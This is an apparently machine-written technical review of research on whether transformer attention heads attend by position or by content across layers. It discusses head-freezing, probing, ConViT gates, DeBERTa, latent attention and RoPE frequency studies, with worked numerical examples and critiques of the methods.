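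The paper puts the largest loss at 20%, but RoBERTa's score for grammatical sentences fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a relative loss of 34%. The 20% figure may refer to percentage points.

Freezing half the heads had almost no effect in most cases and sometimes slightly improved the score. Freezing all the heads lowered scores most for the models that had originally scored best, which suggests that these models made more use of input-dependent attention.

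Performance fell more on predicting hidden words, the task BERT was trained on. Hassid and colleagues measured it by negative log perplexity, where higher is better. The scores of the three 12-layer models fell by 1 to 1.5 from about −2. Hassid and colleagues suggest that these models had specialised in the task, so any change to their design harmed their performance. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, a similar model with a different training task, whose score fell by only 0.44. But ELECTRA started at −3.51 and had less room to fall, so the result doesn't rule out that predicting words requires more content-driven attention.

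### Which heads the models could do without

To choose which half to freeze, Hassid and colleagues temporarily gave each head a mixture of its normal attention $A$ and its average $C$:

$$B = \lambda A + (1 - \lambda)\, C$$

They trained $\lambda$ along with the classifier, starting from 0.5, and then froze the heads with the lowest values. They don't report how many of these heads were in each layer, so the experiment doesn't directly show how the input's influence on attention varies with depth.

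On the sentence-inference task, freezing heads from the first layer upward, or from the last layer downward, did worse than following the learned $\lambda$ values at every fraction tested. If the dispensable heads had filled the early layers and the necessary ones the late layers, freezing upward should have done about as well as following $\lambda$. This is some indirect evidence against a clean division between early and late layers, though a weaker trend with depth could still exist.

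Even a full list by layer would not directly test whether attention becomes more content-driven across layers, because freezing shows whether the model needs a head's attention to change with the input, not how much it changes. A head's attention can depend strongly on content and still be dispensable if the task doesn't use the head's information or another head supplies it.

### Freezing heads in newer models

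Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, do report the layers, for models that generate text from left to right. They trained a model with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. Halfway through training, they froze the 36 heads whose attention varied least between texts. Each frozen head used a pattern with one learned preference for each position, $\alpha$, and one for each distance, $\rho$:

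$$P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\alpha(j) + \rho(i-j)}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{\alpha(k) + \rho(i-k)}}$$

This pattern contains no information about the tokens, so the frozen heads can attend only by position. In three training runs, 21 to 24 of the 36 frozen heads were in the first four layers, compared with the 12 expected from an even spread. After the second half of training, perplexity was 0.77% higher than in the normal model.

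This is some of the clearest evidence for early positional heads, but the measure understates variation in heads that spread their attention widely, because Li and colleagues square the differences between attention weights. Suppose one head puts all its weight on a single token and another puts 0.01 on each of 100 tokens. In a second text, both heads attend to entirely different positions. Each weight involved differs from its average across the two texts by 0.5 for the first head and 0.005 for the second. The sum of squares per text is 0.5 for the first head and 0.005 for the second, although both changed their targets completely. Vig and Belinkov's formula uses absolute differences and gives both heads 0.5.

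The frozen heads had unusually broad attention, giving 19% of it to the latest 64 tokens, compared with 41% for other heads in the same layers. Early layers may contain so many frozen heads partly because early attention is broad. Clark and colleagues also found very broad heads in BERT's first layers. But breadth doesn't fully explain the pattern, because when Li and colleagues controlled for layer and entropy, low variance still predicted that freezing a head would do little harm.

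The small rise in perplexity is weaker evidence of what the heads had been doing, because the rest of the model had time to adapt. In one comparison, the averaged patterns raised perplexity by 0.66%, and random positional patterns in the same heads raised it by less than 0.8%. When Li and colleagues froze a quarter of the heads at the end of training, perplexity rose by 8.2%.

They also froze about 10% of the heads in Qwen3-4B, an already trained model with 36 layers, without further training. They chose the heads in two ways, by the variance score and by a score based on KL divergence, which measures how far each head's attention distribution in a text differs from its average distribution.

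| Selection score | Layers 1–12 | Layers 13–24 | Layers 25–36 | Average change in accuracy on five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 37 heads | 31 heads | 47 heads | −0.37 points |
| KL divergence | 50 heads | 18 heads | 47 heads | −3.27 points |

Neither row shows a steady decline in fixed attention with depth. The heads with the lowest variance were most common in the last third, while those selected by KL score were common at both ends and rare in the middle. Some of the late heads may be attention sinks, which a fixed pattern can easily reproduce. The counts cover only the most stable tenth of the heads, so they don't measure the balance of position and content in each layer. They do show that the concentration in the small model's early layers doesn't occur in every decoder.

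A model without input-dependent attention can still do well on some tasks. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained models based on Llama with random, fixed attention in every layer. These models scored 92.6% at classifying the sentiment of reviews, compared with 90.6% for a normal model. On a task that required finding the value paired with a given key earlier in the sequence, they scored only 11%, compared with 100% for the normal model. Sentiment scores, which also made up part of Hassid and colleagues' average, are therefore a poor test of whether a model uses content-driven attention.

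### What probing measures

Other research on BERT uses probing to measure what information its hidden states contain at each layer. Researchers keep the model unchanged and train a small classifier to predict some property, such as a word's part of speech, from the hidden states. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) probed BERT for eight kinds of linguistic information.

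They first gave the classifier only the initial word vectors and then added one layer at a time. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement when layer $\ell$ becomes available, the expected layer is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell}$$

By this and a second measure, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which words refer to the same thing).

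The order describes averages, which can hide a wide spread. If the score rises by 10 points at layer 2 and by 5 at layer 8, the expected layer is (10 × 2 + 5 × 8) / 15 = 4, although the score did not change at layer 4. Tenney and colleagues found that syntactic information was fairly concentrated, but semantic information was spread over nearly all layers. Individual sentences could also depart from the order. In a sentence about a player who "smoked" Toronto, BERT's hidden states first marked "Toronto" as a city, and as a team only after they contained its role in the sentence.

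A positional head can add semantic information to a hidden state, so these results are not evidence of whether heads attend by position or by content. In "New York", for example, a previous-token head at "York" copies information from "New". A classifier may then recognise a city at that layer, even though the head would have attended to the previous token whatever it was. Conversely, a duplicate-token head in an early layer can match content without adding new semantic information.

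When Hassid and colleagues froze every attention matrix in RoBERTa, their classifier still scored 0.89 on names and 0.93 on parts of speech. The hidden states held this information even though no head's attention responded to content. Tenney and colleagues themselves warn that finding a pattern with a probe doesn't show how the model uses it.

Later papers still cite the 2019 result in support of a general claim about layers. For example, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, cite it for the statement that early layers process syntax and later layers encode more abstract meaning. Their experiments look for a direction in the hidden states that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In five models, the direction separated them best at 56–70% of the model's depth, which they interpret as a transition from syntactic to semantic encoding. But they tested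 no layers in the first half, and they measured hidden states, so using the result to support a shift in attention would require separate measurements of the attention heads.

Newer probing results also complicate the idea that information goes from simple to abstract across layers. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, probed two Llama models with short texts. In the 28-layer model, properties of single objects were clearest in layers 2–7, relations between two objects in layers 8–12, and analogies between four objects in layers 10–15, which roughly fits that order. In the 80-layer model, relations and analogies each peaked around layers 12–16, became harder to detect, and peaked again around layers 25–33.

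Deep layers don't necessarily hold more abstract information. When Bogdan added about 100 words of filler, deeper layers of the smaller model still carried simple relations between two objects from the start of the text. Some datasets were small (60 word pairs and 50 basic analogies), but the double peak appeared in all four experiments on relations and analogies in the larger model.

In *The Changing Geometry of Grammar*, Vallisa, Ravenda and colleagues (2026) found that the timing also depends on the kind of word. For each part of speech, they estimated how many independent directions the hidden states vary in at each layer, using two bidirectional models and two left-to-right models. This number generally rose and fell earlier for function words, such as "the" and "of", than for content words. In Llama 3.2 3B, it peaked for determiners at layers 9, 15 and 19, so the model did not process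 even this one category at a single layer.

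## Models with separate channels for position and content

In an ordinary transformer, the same queries and keys carry both position and content, so researchers have to infer the balance between them from how attention behaves. A few models keep the two separate. The balance is easiest to see in ConViT, an image model in which each head has a learned number that sets how much of its attention comes from position.

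### How ConViT's gate works

Vision transformers cut an image into a grid of square patches and treat each as a token. Convolutional networks, an older kind of image model, combine only neighbouring pixels in each layer. This helps them learn from fewer images but makes it harder to relate distant parts of a picture. To get the benefits of both, *ConViT* (d'Ascoli, Touvron and colleagues, 2021) introduces a vision transformer whose heads start by attending to nearby patches but can learn to attend by content instead.

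The first ten of ConViT's 12 layers use the new kind of head, and the last two use ordinary attention. Each of the new heads computes two attention maps. The content map comes from queries and keys in the usual way. The positional map ignores what the patches contain and uses only $\delta_{ij}$, the offset in rows and columns from patch $i$ to patch $j$. Apart from a constant that the softmax cancels, its logit is

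$$p_{ij} = -\alpha\,\lVert \delta_{ij} - \Delta \rVert^2$$

The head learns a preferred offset $\Delta$ and a strength $\alpha$. If $\Delta$ is one patch to the left and $\alpha$ is large, the head always attends to that patch, like a previous-token head in text. If $\alpha$ is close to zero, the positional map is nearly uniform.

The head then mixes the two maps with a gate $g$ between 0 and 1:

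$$a_{ij} = (1-g)\,\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}} + g\,\frac{e^{p_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{p_{ik}}}, \qquad g = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda}}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the content logit, and $\lambda$ is a number that each head learns. The head uses only the positional map when the gate is 1 and only the content map when it is 0.

Suppose a patch can attend to three others. Patch A resembles it, patch B lies at the offset where the head's positional logit is highest, and patch C does neither. For A, B and C, the content logits are 2.08, 0 and 0, and the positional logits are −10, 0 and −10.

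| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content map | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Positional map | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mixed with a gate of 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| Mixed with a gate of 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Logits added before one softmax | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With a gate of 0.9, A's weight is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and B's is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91. With a gate of 0.1, A's weight rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

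The last row shows why ConViT adds the maps after the softmax. Adding logits before the softmax multiplies their effects, so the larger positional logits leave A with less than a thousandth of the attention, even though its content matches. When the softmax outputs are this close to 0 and 1, very little gradient reaches the content term, which makes it hard for training to correct the imbalance.

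When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained a version that added the logits first, it learned faster than an ordinary vision transformer at first. But its attention still didn't depend on content, and the ordinary model eventually overtook it. A follow-up, *Transformed CNNs* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2021), describes this as greedy, meaning that the head adopts whichever kind of attention is easier at the time and keeps it. The follow-up uses the same gate, but only in the last stage of each network, so it doesn't compare early and late layers.

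### The trained gates

D'Ascoli and colleagues got their main results from a medium-sized ConViT with nine heads per layer, trained for 300 passes through ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. Every gate started at 0.73. The average gate fell in all ten layers during training, so the whole model shifted towards content-based attention. In layers 6 to 10 the average reached about zero, but in layers 1 to 5 some heads kept high gates.

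Heads in the same layer could differ greatly. In layer 2 of the smallest ConViT, two of the four heads attended mainly by content and two mainly by position. One of the positional heads attended to a small neighbourhood and the other to a wider area.

This change with depth supports the weakest version of the claim for ConViT, that content-driven attention is more common in deep layers. The evidence for a switch from mainly positional to mainly content-driven layers is weaker, because the early layers contain both kinds of head. The change isn't entirely steady either. When d'Ascoli and colleagues measured attention distance, the first layer had moved well away from its local starting pattern, while the second had stayed more local. Because the last two layers have no gates, we can't tell from ConViT whether positional attention returns near the output, as it seems to in some language models.

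Four layers used position in the smallest ConViT, five in the medium one and six in the largest. The paper suggests that larger models benefit more from starting with local attention. But these models also have 4, 9 and 16 heads per layer, so a layer in the largest model has more chances to contain at least one head with a high gate.

A head with a gate near zero can still use position, because ConViT also adds an absolute position vector to each patch before the first layer. These vectors can influence the content map through the queries and keys. Removing them from the trained model lowered the smallest ConViT's accuracy from 73.1% to 67.1%, so the model did make some use of position outside the positional maps. The loss was much larger in DeiT, the ordinary vision transformer on which ConViT is based, where accuracy fell from 72.2% to 38.3%.

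### Fixing the gates

If ConViT needed more positional attention in early layers than in late ones, giving every head the same fixed gate should lower its accuracy. d'Ascoli and colleagues tested this by fixing all gates at 0.5, so that position and content had equal shares in all ten layers. They also tried initializing the attention layers randomly instead of with local attention. The table gives the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly after training on all of ImageNet or a tenth of it.

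| First ten layers | All images | A tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Learned gates, local start | 82.2 | 59.7 |
| Fixed gates, local start | 82.0 | 57.4 |
| Learned gates, random start | 81.4 | 56.9 |
| Fixed gates, random start | 81.6 | 54.6 |
| Whole attention layers fixed at their local start | 78.6 | 54.3 |
| Ordinary attention (DeiT) | 79.1 | 47.8 |

When ConViT was trained on all the images, fixing the gates made almost no difference to accuracy. ConViT therefore learns the pattern across layers when its gates can change, but can reach good accuracy without it. Learned gates helped more when training images were scarce, by 2.3 points in both comparisons.

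A head can still adapt when its gate is fixed. For example, training can lower $\alpha$ until the positional map is nearly uniform, so that only the content map picks out particular patches. Equal shares of attention therefore don't imply that position and content had equal influence. The model with completely fixed attention layers could not adapt its attention, yet with all the images it came within 0.5 points of DeiT.

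d'Ascoli and colleagues also changed the gates of a trained ConViT without retraining it. They used the smallest model, which normally scores 73.1%, and set the gates of some or all gated layers to 1 or 0.

| Gated layers changed | Position only (gates at 1) | Content only (gates at 0) |
|---|---|---|
| First 3 | 62.3 | 63.5 |
| First 5 | 35.0 | 53.1 |
| All 10 | 1.3 | 46.8 |

Removing either map from the first three layers reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so the model was using both there. Removing the content map from all ten layers left the model almost unable to classify images, while removing the position map reduced its accuracy by about a third.

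This intervention partly repeats what the gates already show, because setting a near-zero gate to 1 replaces nearly all of the head's attention, while setting it to 0 changes very little. But removing position from only the first five layers left accuracy at 53.1%, and removing it from all ten lowered accuracy to 46.8%. The model therefore still depended to some extent on position in the later layers, even though its share there was small.

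### Position had a head start

The main difficulty in interpreting ConViT's trained gates is that they partly reflect the model's initial bias towards position. All ten layers began with gates of 0.73 and strongly local positional maps.

Since every layer had the same starting gate, the starting value alone can't explain why early and late layers ended up different. Some early heads kept high gates, possibly because position is more useful in early layers or because training changed those gates more slowly. A head whose gate falls from 0.73 to 0.6, for instance, is still mostly positional but has moved towards content.

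The starting pattern still had an effect at the end of training, when ConViT's heads attended over shorter distances in the image than DeiT's. A better test would start the gates at 0.27, which favours content, and check whether the gates in early layers rise. The models with a random start and learned gates could also help, but the paper reports their accuracy and not each layer's final gate values.

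### Attention distance in ordinary vision transformers

Ordinary vision transformers have no built-in preference for nearby patches, so they avoid this problem. They also have no gates, and researchers have mostly measured how far their heads attend. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, measured mean attention distance, as the GPT-2 study did, but across the image instead of along the text. This distance increased with depth, but some heads in the lowest layers already attended to most of the image.

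Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found the same mixture in models trained on about 300 million images. The lowest layers had both local and global heads, and the highest had only global ones. But in large models trained on ImageNet alone, the early heads didn't become local, and the models classified images much less accurately.

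The training method matters as well as the amount of data. In *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026) trained small models, with eight layers and eight heads per layer, on sets of 50,000 to 100,000 images. They compared a basic training method with one that added three techniques, including CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another so that the model has to recognise objects from partial views.

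The study tested all eight combinations of the techniques on CIFAR-100, one of its three datasets. As a fraction of the image diagonal, the most local head's attention distance was at most 0.024 in every model trained with CutMix and at least 0.21 in every model trained without it. Local heads can therefore develop with little data if the training method promotes them. However, the study used one training run per setting, and the effect of the full set of techniques was much weaker on the other two datasets.

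Raghu and colleagues' results appear to conflict with those for DeiT. When d'Ascoli and colleagues trained DeiT on ImageNet alone, its lower layers still became and stayed local, while attention in the upper layers first became more local and then spread out again. CutMix, which is part of DeiT's training recipe, may help explain the difference. Model size could also contribute, since the DeiT they measured was much smaller than the models that failed to develop local heads.

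Attention in these models can shift from partly local to global with depth, but distance is as ambiguous here as in GPT-2. Neighbouring patches often look alike, so a local head may be matching content. On Santiago Toledo and Martínez's grid of 8 × 8 patches, a head that spread its attention evenly would have a distance of roughly 0.4, which is within the range of their models without local heads.

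### DeBERTa

The idea of separating position and content in language models goes back at least to *DeBERTa* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2020). DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, represents each token's content and relative position with separate vectors. Its attention logit is the sum of three terms: content with content, content with position, and position with content. These resemble the first three terms of the four-term formula for absolute position vectors, but they remain separate in every layer. DeBERTa omits the fourth term, position with position, because it adds little when positions are relative.

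Removing either mixed term lowered accuracy on a reading comprehension test from 71.7% to between 69% and 70%. But DeBERTa adds the terms before the softmax, so no single number gives the share of a head's attention that comes from position. The paper demonstrates a separation in the attention logit, but it shows attention patterns only for the last layer and so provides no evidence of a change with depth.

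### Multi-head latent attention

A more recent design, multi-head latent attention, separates position from content as part of a method for saving memory. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced it in its V2 model. Each layer compresses a token's hidden state into a short vector, from which all the heads construct their values and the content part of their keys. A smaller part of each key bypasses the compression and carries position through RoPE. The logit adds the two parts:

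$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^{\text{content}} \cdot k_j^{\text{content}} + q_i^{\text{position}} \cdot k_j^{\text{position}}}{\sqrt{d}}$$

S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, asked whether a trained model keeps position out of the compressed vector. The hidden states that it compresses may already contain some position information, so the compressed vector could contain it too. They trained a model with 24 layers and 114 million parameters, then used probes at eight of the layers to predict properties of tokens from either the compressed vector or the full hidden state. The table gives the probes' accuracy at layer 12, counting from 0.

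| Property | Compressed vector | Full hidden state | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the token is a character in the story | 95.5% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Part of speech | 89.1% | 97.5% | 91% |
| Which token it is | 73.4% | 96.5% | 76% |
| Which of 16 stretches of the text it is in | 21.7% | 37.2% | 58% |

The compressed vector retained 99–100% of the information about characters at every layer tested. Accuracy for position was only 13–22%, compared with 6.25% for guessing, so the compression weakens positional information without removing it. S and colleagues describe this accuracy as close to chance, but 21.7% is more than three times the chance rate. The result for characters is also less impressive than it looks, because the question is yes-or-no and always giving the more common answer might already score well.

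These probes show a separation but no shift towards content with depth. Information about characters was equally available from the first layer to the last. The share of information retained about the exact token fell from 94% in the first layer to 35% in layer 20, then rose to 84% in the last.

The study's classification of heads gives some evidence that structural attention comes before content-driven attention. Previous-token heads appeared mainly in layers 1 to 5, and all five induction heads were in layer 12. But one of the three strongest previous-token heads was in layer 10, and no induction heads appeared after layer 12, which doesn't suggest that content-driven attention keeps increasing. This evidence comes from one training run and simple children's stories. A more direct test would compare the content and position parts of the logit in each layer, but none of the paper's experiments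 does this. Researchers can also split the logits of ordinary models after training, but that split depends on an assumption about what counts as position.

### DSTG-NeoBERT

*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) extended the separation to the hidden states. Its model, DSTG-NeoBERT, attends in both directions like BERT and has six layers with six attention heads each. Each token has a semantic vector with 720 entries and a positional vector with 48. The attention logit between two tokens is the sum of a semantic score, an absolute-position score and a learned number for their relative distance.

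The model adds these scores before the softmax, so one could again dominate the others. To reduce this risk, Lequeu and colleagues gave the semantic and absolute-position queries and keys the same number of entries in each head, so that their scores would have similar spreads.

They classified the heads by removing each score in turn before the softmax and measuring how much the attention changed. If $A$ is a head's normal attention and $A_{\setminus c}$ is its attention without component $c$, the influence of that component is

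$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\Vert\, A_{\setminus c}) = \sum_j A_j \ln \frac{A_j}{A_{\setminus c,\,j}}$$

The measure is zero if removing the component changes nothing. Averaged over 500 documents, it showed that nine of the 36 heads specialized in semantic matching. Absolute position strongly affected the other 27. No head relied mainly on relative distance, but it helped the semantic heads, for example by stopping tokens from attending to themselves.

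Unlike ConViT's gate, these measurements don't give shares of attention. In the example with patches A, B and C, removing the content logits from the summed version would change almost nothing, because the positional logits are so large. A low score can therefore mean that another component is hiding the effect of content.

The names of the two channels are also slightly misleading. The feed-forward network reads both vectors before updating each one, so words and punctuation can affect the positional vector. That vector came to represent how the text divides into sentences and paragraphs, so many of the heads that use it are better described as structural than as purely positional. The semantic vector contained nearly all the information about how far a token was through its sentence, so a semantic head could still follow position within a sentence.

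The paper describes no trend across layers in the number of semantic heads, so it too shows a separation between position and content but not a shift from one to the other. But the positional vectors did change with depth. Tokens from the same sentence grouped more distinctly in later layers, which suggests a move from position to text structure within the positional channel.

In a comparison model with ordinary absolute position vectors, a probe could recover a token's position well from the hidden states of the first five layers, but much less well from those of the sixth and last. To find out why, Lequeu and colleagues trained a second DSTG-NeoBERT that used both its positional and semantic vectors to predict masked words, whereas the original used only the semantic ones. The second model's positional vectors also lost much of their information about position in the last layer. Training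 a model to predict words can therefore remove information about position from its final hidden states, even when earlier layers preserve it.

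## Gemma 7B: which rotation frequencies each layer uses

Many language models don't represent position separately. They use RoPE, which rotates some parts of each query and key quickly and others slowly, and only the fast parts respond strongly to small changes in distance. *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) used this difference to study Gemma 7B, an open model from Google with 28 layers of 16 heads. Slow rotation dominated in every layer, and fast rotation was most visible in the first and last layers.

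### How RoPE divides the attention logit

RoPE cuts each query and key into pairs of entries and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. At position $i$, it turns the $m$-th arrow by $i\,g_m$ radians. Leaving out the scaling, the attention logit is a sum over the pairs:

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m=1}^{d/2} \lVert q_i^{(m)}\rVert\,\lVert k_j^{(m)}\rVert \cos\!\big(\phi_{ij}^{(m)} + (i-j)\,g_m\big), \qquad g_m = 10{,}000^{-2(m-1)/d}$$

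Here $\phi_{ij}^{(m)}$ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation, and $g_m$ is the pair's frequency, the angle it turns per token. Gemma 7B has 128 pairs per head. Over ten tokens, the fastest pair turns 10 radians, more than one and a half full circles, and the slowest turns about 0.001 radians. The table shows the cosine for a query and key that point the same way before rotation, where 1 is a perfect match.

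| Pair | Turn per token (radians) | 1 token apart | 10 tokens apart | 1,000 tokens apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 1 | 0.54 | −0.84 | 0.56 |
| Middle | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.84 |
| Slowest | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Fast pairs can mark an exact distance, but they are poor at matching two words that may be any distance apart. Slow pairs can match content almost regardless of distance, but they barely distinguish one position from the next.

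Over the 8,192 tokens that Gemma 7B can read, even the slowest pair turns 0.88 radians, which reduces the value of a perfect match by about a third. Barbero and colleagues prove that if the text is long enough, a head with a single rotating pair can't reliably pick out a chosen token at every position. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes a related trade-off between stable matching and sensitivity to neighbouring positions, which become harder to combine as texts grow longer. One remedy is to replace the 10,000 in the formula with a larger base. Llama 3.1 8B uses 500,000, so its slowest pair turns only about 0.3 radians over 128,000 tokens.

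### The size of queries and keys at each frequency

A pair can't add more to the logit than the length of its query part times the length of its key part. Barbero and colleagues therefore measured these lengths, or norms, for every pair in every layer, averaging over ten Shakespeare quotations and the layer's 16 heads.

The norms were largest at low frequencies in all layers. High frequencies had noticeably larger norms in the very first and last layers than in the rest. Value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate, didn't show this pattern, so the pattern probably comes from the rotation. Queries gave very similar results on Italian, Chinese, Python code and arithmetic, so the choice of Shakespeare is less of a concern.

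The pattern is also learned. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after training. All frequencies had nearly equal strength when the weights were random, but most of the strength was at low frequencies after training. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang, 2025) found that the dimensions that RoPE rotates most did not help three language models answer questions about long texts.

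Norms only set an upper limit on a frequency's influence, though. If the query and key arrows are at right angles after rotation, they contribute nothing to the logit, however long they are. Wu and colleagues' measure, the squared strength of each frequency's contribution, has the same limitation because it equals the squared query norm times the squared key norm, which leaves out the angle.

Averaging across heads also hides how few of them may be responsible for a high norm. If two of 16 heads have a norm of 10 at some frequency and the others have a norm of 1, the average is only about 2.1. In Gemma's first layer, two heads stood out for their use of high frequencies. One attends to the previous token and the other to the current token. Barbero and colleagues call the second a diagonal head because its attention map is a diagonal line.

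### How a head attends to the previous token

Barbero and colleagues give a simple construction for a positional head. First, give every token the same query, whatever the token is. Then give every token the same key, which is the query turned forward by one token's rotation. Turning the key forward compensates for the one-token gap, so the two arrows line up exactly when the key is one position back. If the query has squared length $L$ in a pair with frequency $g$, the logit at distance $r$ is

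$$L\cos\!\big((r-1)\,g\big)$$

This is largest at $r = 1$. Making $L$ larger widens the gaps between logits, and the softmax turns them into sharper attention.

A single pair isn't enough in practice because it repeatedly returns to nearly the same angle. Suppose $L$ is 20 and the pair turns 1 radian per token. Seven tokens back, it has turned six radians from its best position, almost a full circle. The table adds a second pair that turns 0.5 radians per token, also with $L = 20$.

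| Token read | Logit from one pair | Logit from two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 10.8 | 28.4 |
| Previous | 20.0 | 40.0 |
| Two back | 10.8 | 28.4 |
| Seven back | 19.2 | −0.6 |

With one pair, the token seven back would get almost half as much attention as the previous token, but adding the second pair leaves it with practically none, because the second pair points the opposite way at that distance. Slow pairs would help little here because a pair that turns 0.0001 radians per token gives nearly the same logit to all the tokens in the table.

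A single head without position encoding (NoPE) can't produce a sharp previous-token or diagonal pattern on its own. If a text consists of a start marker and then the same word twice, both copies of the word have the same key in the first layer. The last token must therefore give them equal logits, so neither can get more than half of the attention. The proof covers a single head that works directly on the tokens. In later layers, the causal mask may already have made the two copies' hidden states different, and Barbero and colleagues accept that several NoPE layers together could produce such patterns.

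One way to test whether Gemma uses this construction is to compare each logit with the largest value that the query and key norms allow. For one token in a diagonal head near the output, the limit was 112, and the logits were 97 for the current token and 33 for the previous token. The arrows are therefore closely aligned at distance zero, as the construction requires.

The fit is looser for the previous-token head in the first layer. Its logits for the previous token reached only 18–45% of the limit, though they were still far above those for the current token.

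Diagonal heads with close alignment could still be matching content, because a token's content can match itself. Their strong use of high frequencies favours the positional explanation, as content matching doesn't require them. Text with many repeated words would be a better test, since a head that matches content would spread its attention over all copies of a word.

### Positional heads in the last layer

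Gemma 7B's last layer has a diagonal head that relies mostly on the highest frequencies. Barbero and colleagues found another in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the 32nd. These heads are evidence against the stronger versions of the claim, in which the share of content-driven heads never falls or the model switches to content once and stays there. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also observed that many heads near the output attend to the current or previous token, which is further evidence against those versions.

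This evidence isn't enough to refute those versions for Gemma, because a few positional heads and a larger average norm don't show what share of heads in the last layer are positional, or that this share is higher than in the middle of the model. The weakest version, that content-driven attention is usually more common in deep layers, allows some exceptions in late layers.

The purpose of the late diagonal head is also unclear. Each layer already carries the current token's hidden state forward by adding its output to it, so a head that reads only the current token does something similar. Barbero and colleagues leave the reason open but suggest that the head may be a "bug" of training.

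In *Where Position Matters*, Liu, Kong and Liu (2026) tested how much each layer depends on rotation. They switched RoPE off in one layer at a time, without changing the weights, and measured how much worse the model predicted 500 texts. The table shows how the total increase in error was divided among the layers where the error rose.

| Model | First quarter of layers | Middle half | Last quarter |
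|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 79.6% | 13.7% | 6.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 79.2% | 15.1% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 55.4% | 20.0% | 24.6% |

This strongly supports the first half of the claim, that early layers depend on position. In LLaMA-2-7B, the second layer alone accounts for 41% of the total. Dependence on position returns in the late layers of only one of the four models, Qwen3-30B, where the last quarter of the layers depends on rotation more than the whole middle half does. In the other three models, the last quarter depends on rotation no more than the average of the two middle quarters.

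The test is biased towards early layers, because an error there passes through every later layer. This makes the rise at the end of Qwen3-30B more convincing and the low figures for the other models less convincing. Removing rotation from a late diagonal head could also have little effect if the head's output is largely redundant. Because a model learns its queries and keys with rotation in place, switching it off can disturb content-matching heads as well as positional ones.

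The kind of position encoding can also affect where positional heads form. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing Positional Information*, trained six-layer models to report the distance between two marked words. With RoPE, one head in the first layer did nearly all the positional processing, and removing it cut accuracy by about 60%. When they also added absolute position vectors to the input, this processing was spread more evenly across the first layer's heads and became concentrated in deeper layers instead.

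### What the slow pairs carry

Barbero and colleagues conjecture that low frequencies carry semantic information. Their most detailed example is a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes. In "I'm", it attends from "m" to the apostrophe just before it. If the previous token isn't an apostrophe, it attends to the marker at the start of the text. The head therefore responds to both content and position, and it uses both ends of the frequency range.

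The high frequencies let the head check only the previous position. A slow pair, which turns about 0.0002 radians per token, separates the start marker from other tokens. Before scaling, this pair adds about 25 to the start marker's logit and subtracts about 85 from any other token's. Rotating the vectors printed in the paper by a further 8,000 tokens changes these contributions to about +21 and −106, so the separation holds across the whole context.

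This shows that a slow pair can carry stable information about what a token is. It is weaker evidence for semantic matching, because the pair distinguishes only the start marker from all other tokens, which in effect produces an attention sink.

In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) explains the large norms at low frequencies without reference to meaning. He found that in Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, over 90% of the unusually large key norms were in pairs that don't complete a full circle within the context. Many of these slow pairs lower the logits of distant tokens, which helps heads meant to read nearby tokens. Fast pairs keep returning to the same angle, so without the slow pairs such a head would also attend to some distant tokens.

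In one Phi-1 head, the same kind of slow pair also creates sinks. It contributed positively to only two of more than 800 keys, an end-of-text marker and the first line break. RoPE rotates only half the entries in Phi-1's queries and keys. The other half could match content without any disturbance from rotation, yet the largest norms are in slow rotating pairs, which suggests that the slow rotation itself is useful. Jonasson agrees with Barbero and colleagues that high frequencies produce previous-token heads.

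Wu and colleagues give a more general reason not to equate low frequency with meaning. A slow pair still changes with distance, so it can represent position on a larger scale. They trained a two-layer attention model on sequences made of blocks, in which all the tokens of a block shared a value apart from random noise. The model always had to predict the token 16 places back. As the blocks grew from 32 to 2,048 tokens, the typical frequency in the second layer fell, roughly as 3 divided by the block length. Longer blocks spread the useful information over a wider range of positions but didn't require more content matching. *AdaRoPE* (2026) also reports that the frequencies a head can use well depend on how far back it has to read.

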